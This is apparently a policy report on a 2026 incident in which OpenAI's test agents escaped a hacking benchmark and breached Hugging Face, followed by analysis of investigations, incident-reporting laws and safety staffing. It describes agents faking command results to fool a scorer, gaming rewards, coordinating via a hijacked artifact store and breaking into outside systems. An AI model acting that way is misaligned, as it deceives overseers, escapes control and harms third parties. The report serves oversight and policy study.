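Hugging Face could work out how the intruder had moved through its systems, but it needed OpenAI's help to find out where the intruder came from. The companies might have made the link sooner if OpenAI had searched its agents' records for mentions of Hugging Face on 16 July, when it could have read that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day about its own data, but doesn't mention checking its agents at that stage.

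Whenever a company announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent, all other developers running agents with hacking abilities could search their logs for the victim's addresses and stolen credentials. A coordination centre could circulate a list of these privately, since publishing working credentials would expose them to other attackers.

OpenAI then had to work out internally which models, test runs and instructions were involved, and stop related copies. By 23 July it had reported shutting down everything using the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

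### Finding the root causes

Many agents started looking for shortcuts because they had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer could be more likely to join the board.

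Training sometimes rewarded shortcuts, which made further shortcuts more likely. In one exercise, a model had to rebuild a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a reward. OpenAI reports that unauthorised probing of infrastructure increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. It reports no comparison with a similar model trained without these rewards, so the evidence suggests that the rewards were a cause but doesn't measure how much of the behaviour they explain.

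OpenAI has not fully explained why it let the tests continue. Its on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, yet the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. It does not say why the on-call staff thought the tests could go on, or whether anyone worried about the cost of stopping them.

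The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover those decisions, which OpenAI is reviewing separately. The reports of 26 August therefore don't explain them, although they are probably what other developers could learn most from. Any company can set an impossible task by accident, and a good response to the first warning can stop the agents before they reach anyone else.

METR had already proposed a deeper inquiry in July. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

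### Checking the corrective actions

The software repairs were the easiest to verify, because anyone who uses Artifactory can check whether they have the repaired version. OpenAI reported the vulnerabilities to JFrog, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight CVE entries. But OpenAI had already blocked one set of vulnerabilities when it rebuilt the store on 6 July, and agents found another way onto the internet within two days. Repairing each vulnerability is necessary, but it does not stop agents from looking for more.

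OpenAI's other promises cover network security, monitoring, training and incident response. The most useful are specific enough to test. For example, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. Under this rule, staff should have paused the test after the June alert unless they could show that the alert was false.

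Other promises are harder to assess. Under "Changes made", the report lists several tools that OpenAI says it is still developing, including one to halt tests across the company. It gives no completion dates and names no outside body to check the work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the work. An outside team could return after six months, set off test alerts without warning the staff, and publish how long the staff took to respond.

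### Post-mortems and accident inquiries

Software companies commonly write a post-mortem after a breach, describing what happened, what caused it and what they plan to fix. Many engineers try to avoid blaming individuals in it so that colleagues will be candid. The company decides what to publish. OpenAI's report follows this model, with much more technical detail than most.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the companies involved and of the regulator that sets safety rules. Airlines and manufacturers supply engineers because they know the aircraft best, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The NTSB decides the probable cause.

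| | Company post-mortem | METR and Redwood | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | The company | OpenAI invited them | The Board, under federal law |
| Who sets the scope? | The company | Agreed with OpenAI, which chose the dates | The Board |
| How do investigators get evidence? | They already hold it | They ask the company | They can issue subpoenas |
| Who controls the text? | The company | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The Board |
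| Who checks the repairs? | The company | Outside their scope | The Board tracks responses to its recommendations |

The NTSB usually publishes its factual evidence separately from its conclusions, so readers can disagree with the conclusions without doubting the evidence. It cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations.

Software security briefly had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022. It was made up of officials and private experts who studied major incidents. Its 2024 report on a breach of Microsoft's email service found that Microsoft had published an explanation it could not support and had taken months to correct it. The board had no power to demand evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

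### The case for compulsory investigation

An invited investigator depends on the company for access and may want to be invited again. Wijk and colleagues knew that a report could discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back, and could ask about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July even if the company preferred not to discuss them.

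Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it could not see most of the evidence about why the attack happened. A company harmed by another company's agents has a good claim to an independently checked explanation, whether or not a law required OpenAI to report the breach.

One objection is that investigators would learn trade secrets. This case suggests that developers can protect those secrets by limiting what investigators publish, without limiting what they see. OpenAI let the investigators read the full transcripts before it removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, and it allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' private reasoning. The investigators say that, apart from omissions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A compulsory system would also need rules to stop investigators from taking the information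 to a competitor.

Legal exposure is a more serious problem, because engineers may speak less freely if their words could appear in a lawsuit. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to give a report on its data breach to customers who were suing it, even though the company had commissioned the report through its lawyers. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of damages cases but leaves the underlying facts available. The same rule could work for AI incidents without protecting developers from paying for the harm.

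There are also too few qualified investigators. Three people needed six days on site, large amounts of computing power and substantial help from OpenAI to answer seven questions about one incident. The NTSB, by comparison, has about 400 employees and can recruit from a long-established profession. An AI board would have to start with incidents in which an agent breaks into someone else's systems or causes serious harm, because it could not investigate every minor error, such as an agent submitting the wrong form.

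Compulsory investigation might also make developers search their old transcripts less thoroughly for incidents, if finding one automatically led to a long public inquiry. That would matter because most of the victims described earlier had not noticed what had happened until a developer told them. A law could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep and search those transcripts, and by penalizing them more heavily for concealing an incident than for reporting one.

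## Laws that require incident reports

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the EU already required developers to report some AI incidents, and New York had passed a similar law. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

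The table sets the AI laws beside the older rules for software, investors and personal data.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
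| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
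| US securities rules | Public companies | Investors | Four business days after finding the incident material | Varies |
| US state breach laws | Organisations that lose personal data | The people affected, sometimes regulators | Varies by state | Varies by state |

### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

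The duty applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, even if the company never releases it. The penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that trained such a model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under that clause. For the smallest company covered, the maximum fine amounts to 0.2% of a year's revenue.

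A report needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, so officials would learn that something went wrong but not necessarily why. A developer can write the report in an hour and amend it later.

The legislature exempted these reports from public records requests, saying they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary of the reports in anonymised, combined form. Only a few companies train models this large, so a summary detailed enough to be useful may identify the developer.

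The office also accepts reports from the public, but it is only required to review those from developers. Public reports could be important. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

SB 53 also lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own rules. The standard can be a guidance document, and it need not require reports to California. A developer that chose this route would violate state law if it then failed to meet the federal standard. California could therefore, in principle, make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opted for it, provided the guidance was at least as strict as SB 53.

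### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

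OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk under SB 53. But the law defines that risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and the breach was far too small to qualify.

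The words "single incident" could exclude very large losses. For example, copies of one agent might steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, for a total of $2 billion. If each theft counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list this counting problem among the field's open questions.

The best argument for reporting the Hugging Face breach is based on the clause on deception, which requires no injury. Some agents had faked the results of commands, and OpenAI could not easily say that it had designed ExploitGym to elicit deception, because ExploitGym was a test of hacking. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, so a developer could reasonably conclude that their deception did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Because the developer makes the first decision, it could also reach that conclusion to avoid reporting.

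Under this wording, a developer would have no duty to report an agent that openly left its test environment and broke into a hospital's network without hurting anyone. But the duty might apply if the agent lied to the developer about what it was doing.

SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model, acting autonomously and without a user's request, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Applying that test would still have required judgment, but an agent's attack on another company would have been much more likely to meet it than to meet SB 53's. In its analysis, a California Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says Newsom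 should have signed SB 1047.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so if the Act had been in force and had covered the breach, the company would have had until 23 July to report it. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have had until 4 August.

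The Act would not have helped, however, because its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. New York's deadline is shorter, but it applies to the same narrow set of events. An earlier version of the Act set its threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but also covered autonomous behaviour that indicated an increased risk of such harm.

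Neither state's deadline would speed up the discovery of an incident, and slow discovery caused most of the delay with the false police tip. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how thoroughly a developer must search its records.

### The EU's rule for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

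The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model led to | Deadline after the provider learns of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

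The provider then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

The Hugging Face breach fits the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches well, and that category doesn't require a death. A five-day deadline starting on 20 July would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report. The duty to report already existed at the time of the breach, but the Commission couldn't impose the main penalty, fines on model providers, until 2 August.

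### Whether the EU rule would cover a similar breach

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the breach but may not cover future incidents. The Act's wording leaves developers at least two ways to avoid reporting.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The Act, unlike the Code, has no category for cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that a break-in alone is not a serious incident.

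EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so the agents' taking of a Hugging Face user's private file could qualify if the file contained a European's personal data. Copying only a company's source code would be harder to fit into the definition, because the original stays intact. The Commission's draft guidance on the same term, written for high-risk systems, considers how permanent any damage to property is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

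The Act may also not apply to a model that has not been released. Its duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and its recitals exempt models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. If the unreleased research model had carried out the July breach without GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

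California's law clearly covers unreleased models, but it excludes most incidents that injure no one. The EU's rule also covers less severe harm, but it may not apply to models that a company keeps in-house. If an unreleased model broke into another company and copied its code, its developer might not have to report the incident under either law.

### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act is a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of an electricity network. It uses the same definition of a serious incident, but the provider reports to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. Article 73 has no five-day category for cybersecurity breaches.

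The deadline starts when the provider establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Taylor Wessing notes that the provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later, but must investigate and take corrective action straight away. Before it tells the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find. This rule would be useful for general-purpose models too, because much of the evidence about the Hugging Face breach depended on copies that OpenAI made after the event.

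According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies have complained that the definition is hard to apply because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. Mistakes could lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, and the first now apply from December 2027.

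Article 73 did not cover the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI's test agents were not a high-risk system. But a single product can fall under both Article 73 and Article 55. If a hospital used a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model and the model's error killed a patient, the system's maker would report under Article 73 and the model's developer might have to report under Article 55.

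### Software, securities and data rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, is the closest legal equivalent for software vulnerabilities. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act has similar rules for severe incidents that affect a product's security.

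If OpenAI's agents had exploited the vulnerabilities in Artifactory after 11 September, JFrog might have had to report those vulnerabilities, even though it had nothing to do with the agents. That would depend on whether an agent counts as a "malicious actor", because the Act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited only if such an actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An agent trying to pass a test may not be malicious in any ordinary sense. Regulators could settle this by judging the intrusion and ignoring the agent's motive, since the motive doesn't change how dangerous the vulnerability is to the product's other users.

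The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of exploited vulnerabilities even when no one has suffered serious harm, which is a much lower threshold than the AI laws set. It can do this partly because "exploited vulnerability" is a fairly definite category. A developer would find it harder to list every time a model exceeded its instructions.

American securities rules require public companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. A company must report an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely financial effect within four business days of deciding that it is material, according to a September explainer from the Singapore broadcaster CNA. OpenAI and Hugging Face were private in July 2026, so neither had to file. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so even a public company might not have to disclose under it that its agent had attacked someone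 else's network.

All 50 US states have breach notification laws, which normally apply to the organisation that held the data. Hugging Face would therefore have had to give notice after the July attack if the stolen files contained the kinds of data these laws cover. The EU's data protection rules work similarly.

None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face what its agents had done. The state and EU AI laws require reports to governments, securities rules require disclosure to investors, and breach laws mainly require the victim to notify its own users. OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly anyway, but a legal deadline for telling the victim would have helped in the Medicare case.

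### The White House demand

As of September 2026, no general federal law required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, CNA reported. The Trump administration's framework for voluntary pre-release testing had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

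The administration changed its tone in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called this a critical national security duty and said it would not tolerate late reports, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The Force also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected parties and the public, and to compensate those harmed.

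This requirement is broader than any of the statutes. It covers the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach and probably the 20 visa forms. It is also the only measure here that clearly calls for a developer to work with the victim. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the statement included no penalties and no means of monitoring compliance. The statement also cited no law that created the duty, and nobody has published an accompanying definition of "incident".

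Companies still have reasons to comply. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within about a day in June, so developers know that officials can apply pressure in other ways. CNA adds that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead the public about safety, which could include hiding a known danger. But companies cannot plan around such pressure as they can around a written deadline, and a later administration could drop the demand.

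### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a reporting requirement by the start of December 2026. A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but that none had reached the floor.

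The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

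Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, has been rewriting the bill. Her version would require more kinds of incident report and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it. To become law, it would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

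Other proposals differ mainly in what they would count as reportable. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework lists loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, so it would cover the Hugging Face breach. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act covers flaws as well as incidents, but reporting would be voluntary.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would have developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers. Giving evaluators a duty to report is a good idea because the developer would no longer be the only one deciding whether an event qualifies. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting,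 giving companies a single national rule but preventing states from setting a stricter one.

### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI, a research institute, wants mandatory reporting to cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. These changes would close the gaps the July breach exposed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

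The deadline would matter as much as the definition. If the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June had been a reportable near-miss, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June. That report would have helped only if an official had read it quickly and persuaded or ordered OpenAI to stop the tests, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order a stop.

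GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve. It wants more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its operator, because without them a victim may not know which company should have filed a report.

Under both the California and EU rules, a developer can report an incident to the government without other developers learning anything from it. GovAI would require a developer to plan its repairs, have someone check that it made them, and share the lessons across the industry. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum also favours getting timely, usable information to the people who can act on it. A short technical bulletin after each serious case would help other developers more than an annual count of anonymous incidents.

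Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view California's approach more favourably in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. They see SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while government checks their claims. They still want California to ensure that officials get enough information about serious incidents, and they consider how to sort incoming reports one of the main early decisions. Some contributors now work for AI companies, and one works at the office that receives the reports.

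OpenAI has also asked for binding national rules. In its June strategy paper, it called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder notes that such rules would also favour large, well-funded companies. Audits would help incident reporting most, because an auditor with access to a developer's records could find events the developer had failed to report.

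### The case against broader duties

A duty to report every near-miss could make the important ones hard to find, because AI agents under test often try forbidden actions. If five developers each reported 100 near-misses a week, an agency would receive 26,000 reports a year. With ten analysts, each able to examine two reports per working day, it could examine about 5,000 of them.

The law could reduce this problem by excluding attempts that the developer's controls blocked. A developer would report promptly if an agent got past a control and reached an outside system or the developer's own sensitive systems, and would report less serious cases in a quarterly summary. This rule would require prompt reports of the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. The false police tip would go in the summary if the law excluded ordinary use of a public form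 from prompt reporting. The rule would miss some important warnings, but officials would have a reasonable chance of reading the reports they received.

Companies also worry about liability. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but not from use in lawsuits. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write as little as possible, and the statute's "short and plain statement" leaves room for that. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and recover it gradually by participating in good faith.

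GovAI proposes a trial of such a safe harbour for candid, early reports. The protection should be narrow. A law could keep the report itself out of court but not the underlying facts, as US law does with the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board. It could also reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly. Blanket immunity would make reporting more attractive, but a company such as Hugging Face would have to pay for the damage from another company's experiment.

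The hardest of these problems is deciding how much to keep secret. A detailed report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, and spies and criminals would have good reason to target an agency holding many such reports. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets. But if officials keep everything confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are reporting or whether the agency acts on the reports. The agency could publish a brief notice of each serious incident within weeks, naming the developer and the type of failure, and withhold the technical details until the affected systems were safe.

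## Safety staff and published safety documents

A reporting law only works if someone at the developer notices an incident and understands what it means. OpenAI's on-call staff noticed the warning signs on 27 June 2026 but let the test continue. A developer's response to such signs depends on who is on duty and what they have the authority to do.

### The people a developer needs

Someone has to read incoming reports, reject the invalid ones and pass on the rest. Large software vendors give this job to their product security incident response team. An AI developer needs similar staff, as well as access to specialists who can judge whether an answer about a medicine or a nerve agent is dangerous.

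Each valid report then needs an engineer who owns the repair. In software, this is usually whoever maintains the faulty code. A jailbreak has no obvious owner, because the teams that handle the model's training, its filters and the product could each fix part of the problem. Unless a manager assigns the repair to one of them, each can reasonably wait for the others.

During an incident, one person should coordinate the response, decide who does what and record the decisions. Software companies call this person the incident commander, a term they borrowed from firefighting. In a control incident, the commander has to understand both networks and the behavior of AI agents.

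The investigator should come from outside the team responsible for the model. A product security team usually has some distance from its cases because other people wrote the code. When an agent misbehaves, the people who understand the model best may be the ones who chose its training rewards, so they should supply evidence but not write the conclusions. The investigator can still be an employee, as long as they report to a different manager.

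Someone needs the authority to stop a training run or test. Software security teams can hold back a release or disconnect a server, but they seldom have to interrupt work that occupies thousands of expensive chips. The person on call should be able to stop a run at any hour without asking the manager whose deadline depends on it.

Automation can relieve some of the pressure on that person. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools trigger a pause if staff cannot resolve an alert in time. Anthropic's equivalent blocks an action that looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a human. With an automatic stop, staff have to justify continuing rather than stopping, which is much easier to get right.

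People still have to make the larger decisions, such as whether to pause work. After its July incidents, Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Anthropic explains what it paused and why, but not who can order or end such a pause.

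### How quickly a backlog grows

The number of people needed for triage is easy to estimate. If *r* reports arrive each week, each takes *m* minutes, and each person can spend *h* hours a week reading them, the developer needs

*rm* / 60*h*

people. Suppose an invented company receives 200 reports a week, each report takes 30 minutes, and each member of staff has 25 hours a week for triage after meetings and correspondence. The company needs four people. It sensibly hires five, because some weeks are busier than others and people take holidays. Together they can read 250 reports a week.

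Then a new AI tool makes flaws easier to find, and the number of reports triples to 600 a week. The company now needs 12 people but has only five, who fall behind by 350 reports a week. After four weeks, 1,400 reports are waiting. If the team takes reports in order, a new one will wait more than five weeks before anyone opens it. Even if the number then drops back to 200 a week, the team can clear only 50 old reports a week and will need another 28 weeks to catch up.

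Software can help by merging duplicates. If half of the 600 reports were copies, 300 would remain and the backlog would still grow, though only by 50 a week. The team could also spend three minutes on each report and then read the most serious ones first. The quick look would take 30 hours a week and leave time to read 190 reports in full. If 30 of the 600 were serious, the team could read all of them right away. But if the quick look missed one in ten of these, three a week would end up in the backlog with the trivial ones.

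The time per report also varies widely around the 30-minute average. Staff can recognise a duplicate in a minute, while a suspected biology jailbreak may take a specialist two days to test. A company with many security engineers but only one biologist could have a short queue overall and a dangerously long one for biology.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a human had to decide each case, and Anthropic says that flaws began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

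Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic does not say whether those reviewers were overworked. It has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should reduce such mistakes but will probably slow each review.

Anthropic could clear that queue because it controlled how many environments its own staff produced. A developer does not have that control over reports from outside. It can close its bounty, as the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl did in January 2026 after too many poor AI-written reports, but that does not remove the flaws.

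### What is known about staffing

No leading developer appears to publish how many people handle its flaw reports or incidents. Most public information about safety staff covers reorganisations and resignations, many of them at OpenAI.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders in these fields all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

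The two accounts agree on who does the work and disagree mainly on whether those people are still a team. Specialists who sit with the engineers in their field may repair a flaw sooner. Constantin is concerned that no single team now has an overall view, which would matter for a flaw that involves several fields. The change may do little harm if Jain's office brings the specialists together in such cases, but outsiders cannot see whether it does.

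Several senior people have also left. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites a Financial Times list of departures that includes OpenAI's safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, and its ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team, resigned early in 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specific reason but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

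Anthropic has given one of the few figures on safety staffing. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. The move began in April, so it was not a response to the July incidents, although Anthropic announced it in a post about them on 31 August. The engineers were to return to their old jobs once their teams had met strict criteria, and most teams had met them by early summer.

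The figure of 150 engineers is therefore a poor guide to how many people Anthropic had available when it discovered the break-ins in late July. The engineers' work included blocking outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters and reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights. These are valuable protections, but Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The break-ins happened in such evaluations, some of them while the engineers were on loan.

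### Why headcounts mislead

The number of safety staff at an AI company depends on which jobs are counted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had left. That was alarming for research on the subject, but few of those people would have been answering bug reports. Another company might count everyone who moderates content, secures the network or writes safety policy, and report several hundred safety staff.

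Contractors also make safety staff harder to count. Bounty firms such as HackerOne can sort incoming reports for a developer, so a company with a small team may still answer quickly. A reorganisation can remove a team from the organisation chart even though the same people are doing the same work.

The amount of work per person also varies widely. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. One person spending half an hour on each would have needed about 40 working years to read them all. Reading by hand is impractical at that scale, so the quality of the search software matters more than the number of readers.

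Published safety documents would be more useful if they included how long a finder waits for a reply from a person, how many serious reports are more than a month old, and who can stop a run at night. A developer could publish the first two figures every quarter without revealing any flaw, and companies that run bounties already have the data for them.

### Reports from inside the company

An outsider can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but only an employee is likely to know that a reviewer saw a warning about it and dismissed it. Employees also see unreleased models, tests the company cut short, and arguments about whether to launch. For example, OpenAI's own researchers told METR and Redwood about the earlier message boards.

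Employees would normally take such information to a manager or the safety team, but those people may have made the decision in question, so companies also offer a separate channel, often anonymous. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy as evidence that a developer can describe its channels publicly. A published policy also lets new employees learn the rules without attracting attention by asking a manager.

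California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

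SB 53's whistleblower protection has the same high threshold as its reporting rule. It would probably not protect an engineer worried that a model had sent a false tip to the police. The law also does not list private evaluators such as METR among those an employee may tell.

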